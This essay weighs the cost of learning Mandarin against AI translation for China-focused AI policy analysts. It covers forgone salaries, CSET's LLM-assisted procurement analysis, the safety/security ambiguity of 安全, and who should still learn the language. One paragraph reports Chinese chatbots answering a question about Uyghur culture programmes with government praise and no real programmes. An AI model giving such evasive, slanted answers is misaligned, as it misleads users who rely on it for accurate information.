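Employers that needed to understand a Chinese document used to have little choice but to find someone who could read it. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now translate a Chinese regulation in seconds for almost nothing, while Mandarin still takes as long to learn as it ever did. Whether studying it is still worthwhile depends partly on what the learner gives up to do so.

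### What the study costs

An analyst who spent the official 88 weeks (about 1.7 years) learning Mandarin full-time, instead of earning the $72,000 to $80,000 a year that CSET advertises, would give up $122,000 to $135,000 in pay. The maximum Boren Award of $25,000 would cut that loss to between $97,000 and $110,000.

The analyst shouldn't count on the award, though. Someone already in work would first have to get into a graduate programme and perhaps pay its tuition. With a 30% success rate, an application is worth only $7,500 on average. Course fees matter less. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2018 that university language courses in China cost $300 to $500 a month, or $6,000 to $10,000 over 20 months. Tax would have taken perhaps a quarter of the lost pay, but 88 weeks in a research job would also have given the analyst most of the two years' experience that CSET asks for.

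The sum looks very different for other people:

| Learner | Time out of paid work | Pay given up | After a maximum Boren Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst on CSET's advertised salary | 88 weeks | $122,000–135,000 | $97,000–110,000 |
| Student whose degree takes a year longer | 52 weeks | $50,000–54,000 | $25,000–29,000 |
| Student who fits Chinese into a normal degree | None | None | – |
| Heritage speaker learning to read | 26 weeks | $36,000–40,000 | $11,000–15,000 |
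| Engineer earning $200,000 | 88 weeks | $338,000 | $313,000 |

A student who graduates a year late loses a year of a new graduate's salary, taken here to be what the American Enterprise Institute pays its Taiwan research assistant. A student who fits Chinese into a normal degree loses only the other courses they could have taken. The 26 weeks for a heritage speaker is a guess, and studying ten hours a week for two years would cover the same material without any loss of pay. The engineer's salary is also an illustration, and it doesn't account for an engineer who knows machine learning leaving that skill, which Toner called scarce in 2019, unused for most of two years.

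### What software already does

Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, remarked to Toner in 2025 how strange it was that CSET was founded before people could ask ChatGPT what the PLA Daily says. The PLA Daily is the newspaper of China's military, the People's Liberation Army, and someone who reads no Chinese can now follow it every day.

CSET has used the same technology on a much larger scale. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. They built the dataset in four steps:

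1. They searched procurement documents for Chinese keywords that people had chosen, such as the terms for "swarm" and "human in the loop".
2. They sorted the results twice, once with a longer set of keywords applied to project titles and once by asking gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, whether each notice was about AI.
3. They accepted the answer where the two methods agreed. Where they disagreed, a person read the notice and decided.
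4. The model then pulled out each contract's title, value, winner and bidders, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

McFaul and colleagues call the results accurate, but their description of the method doesn't give the size of the subset or the number of errors they found in it. The task is also easier than interpreting policy, because the name of a winning bidder is either right or wrong. But gpt-4.1-mini was a modest model even in 2025, and newer ones are much better.

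The project still needed people who knew Chinese. The researchers chose keywords, settled disagreements, and looked up the main suppliers on company websites and in business registers. They also thank CSET's translation manager for help. One keyword, 协同攻, appears in their English list as "collaborative approach", but the same three characters also begin the Chinese for "coordinated attack" (协同攻击). The translation didn't affect the search, which used the Chinese, but a reader of the English list would misjudge what the keyword could match.

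Even so, a small team got through nearly 3,000 notices. *China's Military AI Wish List*, which CSET published in February 2026, later drew on thousands of Chinese military requests for proposals. This kind of work needs a few people with very good Chinese and reduces the need for many with fairly good Chinese.

### The falling value of intermediate Chinese

Schneider has come to a similar view about individual careers. In his 2022 guide, ChinaTalk's *China Policy*, he told readers to "get really good at Chinese" and didn't mention machine translation in that advice. In the July 2025 revision, ChinaTalk's *Policy*, he still recommends Chinese, along with a long stay in Taiwan or China, but says AI translation is "really good" and has reduced what an analyst gains from reaching HSK 4 or 5.

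Schneider thinks fluency has held its value better because, together with deep context, it helps an analyst know where to look and what to believe, and allows conversations that a translated document can't replace. If he is right, software has mostly devalued the cheaper part of the course. Getting to level 2 on the ILR scale takes 44 weeks and costs the CSET analyst $61,000 to $68,000 in pay, and it probably leaves them at about the stage where he sees the smallest gain. IAPS nonetheless asked its China-watchers for about HSK 4 in early 2026, perhaps because it wants people who can tell when a translation looks wrong.

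This is only Schneider's judgement, and he has reasons to favour Mandarin. He spent much of 2017 to 2020 learning it, and 80,000 Hours sponsored the revised guide. ChinaTalk does warn readers that people who give career advice mostly recommend what they did themselves. It also jokes that everyone in the field regards their own level of Chinese as the minimum for writing credibly about China.

### Other uses for the time

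The analyst could spend the same 88 weeks on machine learning or statistics, which fit CSET's advertisement better than Chinese does. A journalist who had lived in China for 20 years wrote in a comment on ChinaTalk that employers who say they want China knowledge want some other skill with China knowledge on top. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but Schneider also calls China generalists "a dying breed" and tells readers to combine knowledge of China with a field such as data science.

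Software is taking over technical work as well, which weakens this argument. Schneider told ChinaTalk listeners that in two hours he could now code data visualisations he once assumed would need a team and budget like CSET's. Someone who gives up Mandarin because a chatbot can translate may find that a chatbot can also run their regressions. Knowing enough statistics to notice a bad analysis seems more likely to remain useful, and it takes much less than 88 weeks to learn.

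Many learners never reach a useful level. Wiblin put the share at 90%, but that was an impression, and it covered everyone who takes up a language, most of whom risk only a few evenings. An analyst who resigns to study is presumably more committed, but has far more to lose by stopping halfway. For an organisation that advises thousands of readers, the time lost by those who quit adds up. Nine people who each quit after ten weeks of full-time study have together spent slightly more time than the one person who finishes.

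Toner meant her test to screen out people likely to waste the effort. She told Wiblin and Harris that people who learn only in a classroom often end up repeating stock phrases and never feel at home in the language, so she wanted people to start only if they expected to spend at least six months in the country. The test makes good sense for speaking but is less convincing for reading, which a disciplined person can learn anywhere. However, software is best at reading, so the test may be better advice now than it was in 2019.

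### How long the skill has to last

Fast AI progress could greatly reduce the return on full-time study because the whole cost comes first. If software matches a China specialist's reading and judgement ten years after the course begins, the analyst whose net loss is about $100,000 has 8.3 years to use Chinese after finishing the course. To break even, Chinese has to be worth about $12,000 a year to the analyst. That figure rises to about $30,000 if software takes five years and falls to $5,500 if it takes 20.

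Employers show little sign of paying extra for Chinese, so most of the value of learning it would have to come from doing better work or getting a job that would otherwise go to someone else. There may not be many jobs to get. In 2022 Schneider guessed in ChinaTalk that only about 30 analysts at think tanks and research firms worked on Chinese technology, and in 2025 he still thought policy research had more applicants than posts.

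The delay also matters more if AI timelines are short. Someone who believes the next five years will decide how the United States and China handle advanced AI would spend a third of that time learning to read Chinese.

Toner told ChinaTalk in 2025 that AI might stay "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, and that people would then work alongside it instead of handing over whole jobs. One reason she gave is that most jobs involve messy context that nobody can paste into a chatbot. Knowing which Beijing think tank a ministry listens to is arguably an example. But Toner wasn't certain that AI would stay jagged, and models have improved a great deal since, so a plan to learn Mandarin that needs 20 years to break even looks optimistic.

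### Finding documents and knowing what they mean

A chatbot can translate a document only after someone has found it. Published translations don't solve this, because some take much longer to appear than others. CSET posted an English version of one Chinese standard for generative AI about five weeks after the original appeared in February 2024. But according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, China's guidelines on how to write AI standards came out in July 2024, and CSET translated them in October 2025. An analyst who relied on CSET's translations would have missed the guidelines for 15 months, while one who followed the Chinese sources could have translated them with a chatbot the day they came out.

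Someone who has the Chinese document can still misread a word such as 安全 (ānquán). Zhao (2026) points out in *Not All Anquan Is the Same* that Chinese engineers use it for both "safety" and "security". Safety is mostly about a system harming the people and things around it, for example through a design fault, while security is about someone attacking or misusing the system. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, signalling a shift towards crime and national security, but the two names would be identical in the usual Chinese translation.

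Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, thinks using 安全 for both safety and security confuses Chinese readers too. In his example, a self-driving car's makers argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified, but an attacker could defeat that argument by installing a fake software update. If the review documents call both problems 安全, the reviewers may ask for a better list of hazards and never ask how the company protects its updates. He proposes a separate word, 安保, for security.

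Translators into English have to choose between "safety" and "security" for 安全. The word is "safety" in the title of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the standard that CSET translated in five weeks, but part of "cybersecurity" in the name of TC260, the Chinese national standards committee that wrote it. The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* uses "safety" in its title, but its first principle commits to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a stock phrase from Xi Jinping's foreign policy that a China specialist would recognise at once. Researchers can also miss the double meaning. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares how the US, the EU and China treat AI as a security issue, includes a table that lists 196 occurrences of 安全 and translates it only as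 "safety".

The choice of translation can affect how people read Chinese intentions. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI 安全, or "AI safety and security" in its English version. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw a "strong similarity" between the pledge and international thinking about preventing AI catastrophes.

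Alex Colville disagrees in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). He points to standards that China's internet regulator released three months after the pledge, with input from ten of the 17 companies. The standards list 31 main 安全 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions monthly. Colville concludes that 安全 in the pledge refers first to the Party's political security.

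A bad translation probably doesn't explain this dispute, since Carnegie's China AI project works from Chinese-language sources. Colville's argument depends on knowing that the standards were being developed and who helped write them, which is area expertise. Both readings could be partly right. China Media Project accepts that some of the 31 risks match international ones, and the word is broad enough that one company could sign with rogue AI in mind and another with censorship in mind.

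Zhao didn't test how language models translate 安全. Any current chatbot can explain the two meanings when asked, but a fluent translation has to use one English word each time, and the reader usually can't see that there was a choice. Average scores for translation quality aren't a good way to detect this problem, because a translation can be excellent for 99 sentences and mislead in the one that matters. Readers can easily guard against this by telling the model to leave 安全 in Chinese and explain each use. Anyone can learn to do that in a minute, so this word alone is a poor reason to study Mandarin for 88 weeks. A better reason is to be able to notice similar terms that nobody has yet warned English readers about.

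The choice of model may also matter. Colville asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, about exchange programmes to preserve Uyghur culture. Two answered with statements about the government's good work and named no programmes. He wasn't testing translation, but an analyst who can't read the original should be wary of letting such a model summarise a politically sensitive text.

### Writing to people and talking to them

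Software translations into Chinese are harder to check, because a user who can't read Chinese can't judge their tone. 80,000 Hours had this problem with human translators. The first Chinese name for effective altruism implied a lot of self-sacrifice and sounded like a foreign political ideology. One translation of "existential risk" (生存危机) was very close to the Chinese title of the computer game Resident Evil (生化危机). A current model would probably flag both problems if asked, but the user has to suspect that something is wrong before asking.

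Some information is never written down. Toner told ChinaTalk about a discussion whose Chinese organisers disagreed about whether to focus on superintelligence or on AI development more broadly, a disagreement an outsider is unlikely to find in a published text. Her nine months in Beijing also gave her some sense of how people regarded different companies and which subjects they avoided. Phone apps can interpret a conversation, but people may be less frank with a phone on the table, and the effort of learning the language shows an interest that using an app doesn't.

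80,000 Hours relied mainly on this argument when it forecast in 2018 that Chinese would stay worth learning even as translation apps improved. The forecast has held up fairly well, partly because it covered only conversation, while software has helped most with written Chinese. Several employers still required the language in 2026, but this is only modest support for the forecast because employers can take years to rewrite a job description.

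### Who should still learn

The case for learning Chinese is strongest for jobs that consist of reading it, such as China-watching at IAPS or trade research at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Professional-level reading is a sensible goal for these jobs, because software is already good enough to compete with weaker readers. People who want to work on dialogue between Chinese and Western AI experts have good reason to learn to speak the language, provided they pass Toner's test.

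For technical research or general AI strategy, it makes more sense to use translation software and ask a colleague who reads Chinese to check the passages that a conclusion depends on. This is almost always the better choice for a mid-career engineer, because the engineer's skills are in demand and $338,000 would pay for a lot of professional translation.

Undergraduates have more room to experiment. If Chinese fits into their degree and a year in Taiwan is realistic, they risk little by studying it, and they can stop if AI progress overtakes them. Statistics courses would also be worth taking. Heritage speakers who never learned to read formal Chinese probably gain the most for their effort, since they can already hold a conversation, which is the skill software replaces least well, and need only learn to read.

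The decision is hardest for an analyst in their twenties who has a decent job and speaks no Chinese. Quitting to learn it from scratch seems unwise unless they want one of the few jobs that require the language and expect it to stay useful for at least a decade. They could first take evening lessons with an online tutor, at about $10 an hour, and see whether they are still studying a year later.
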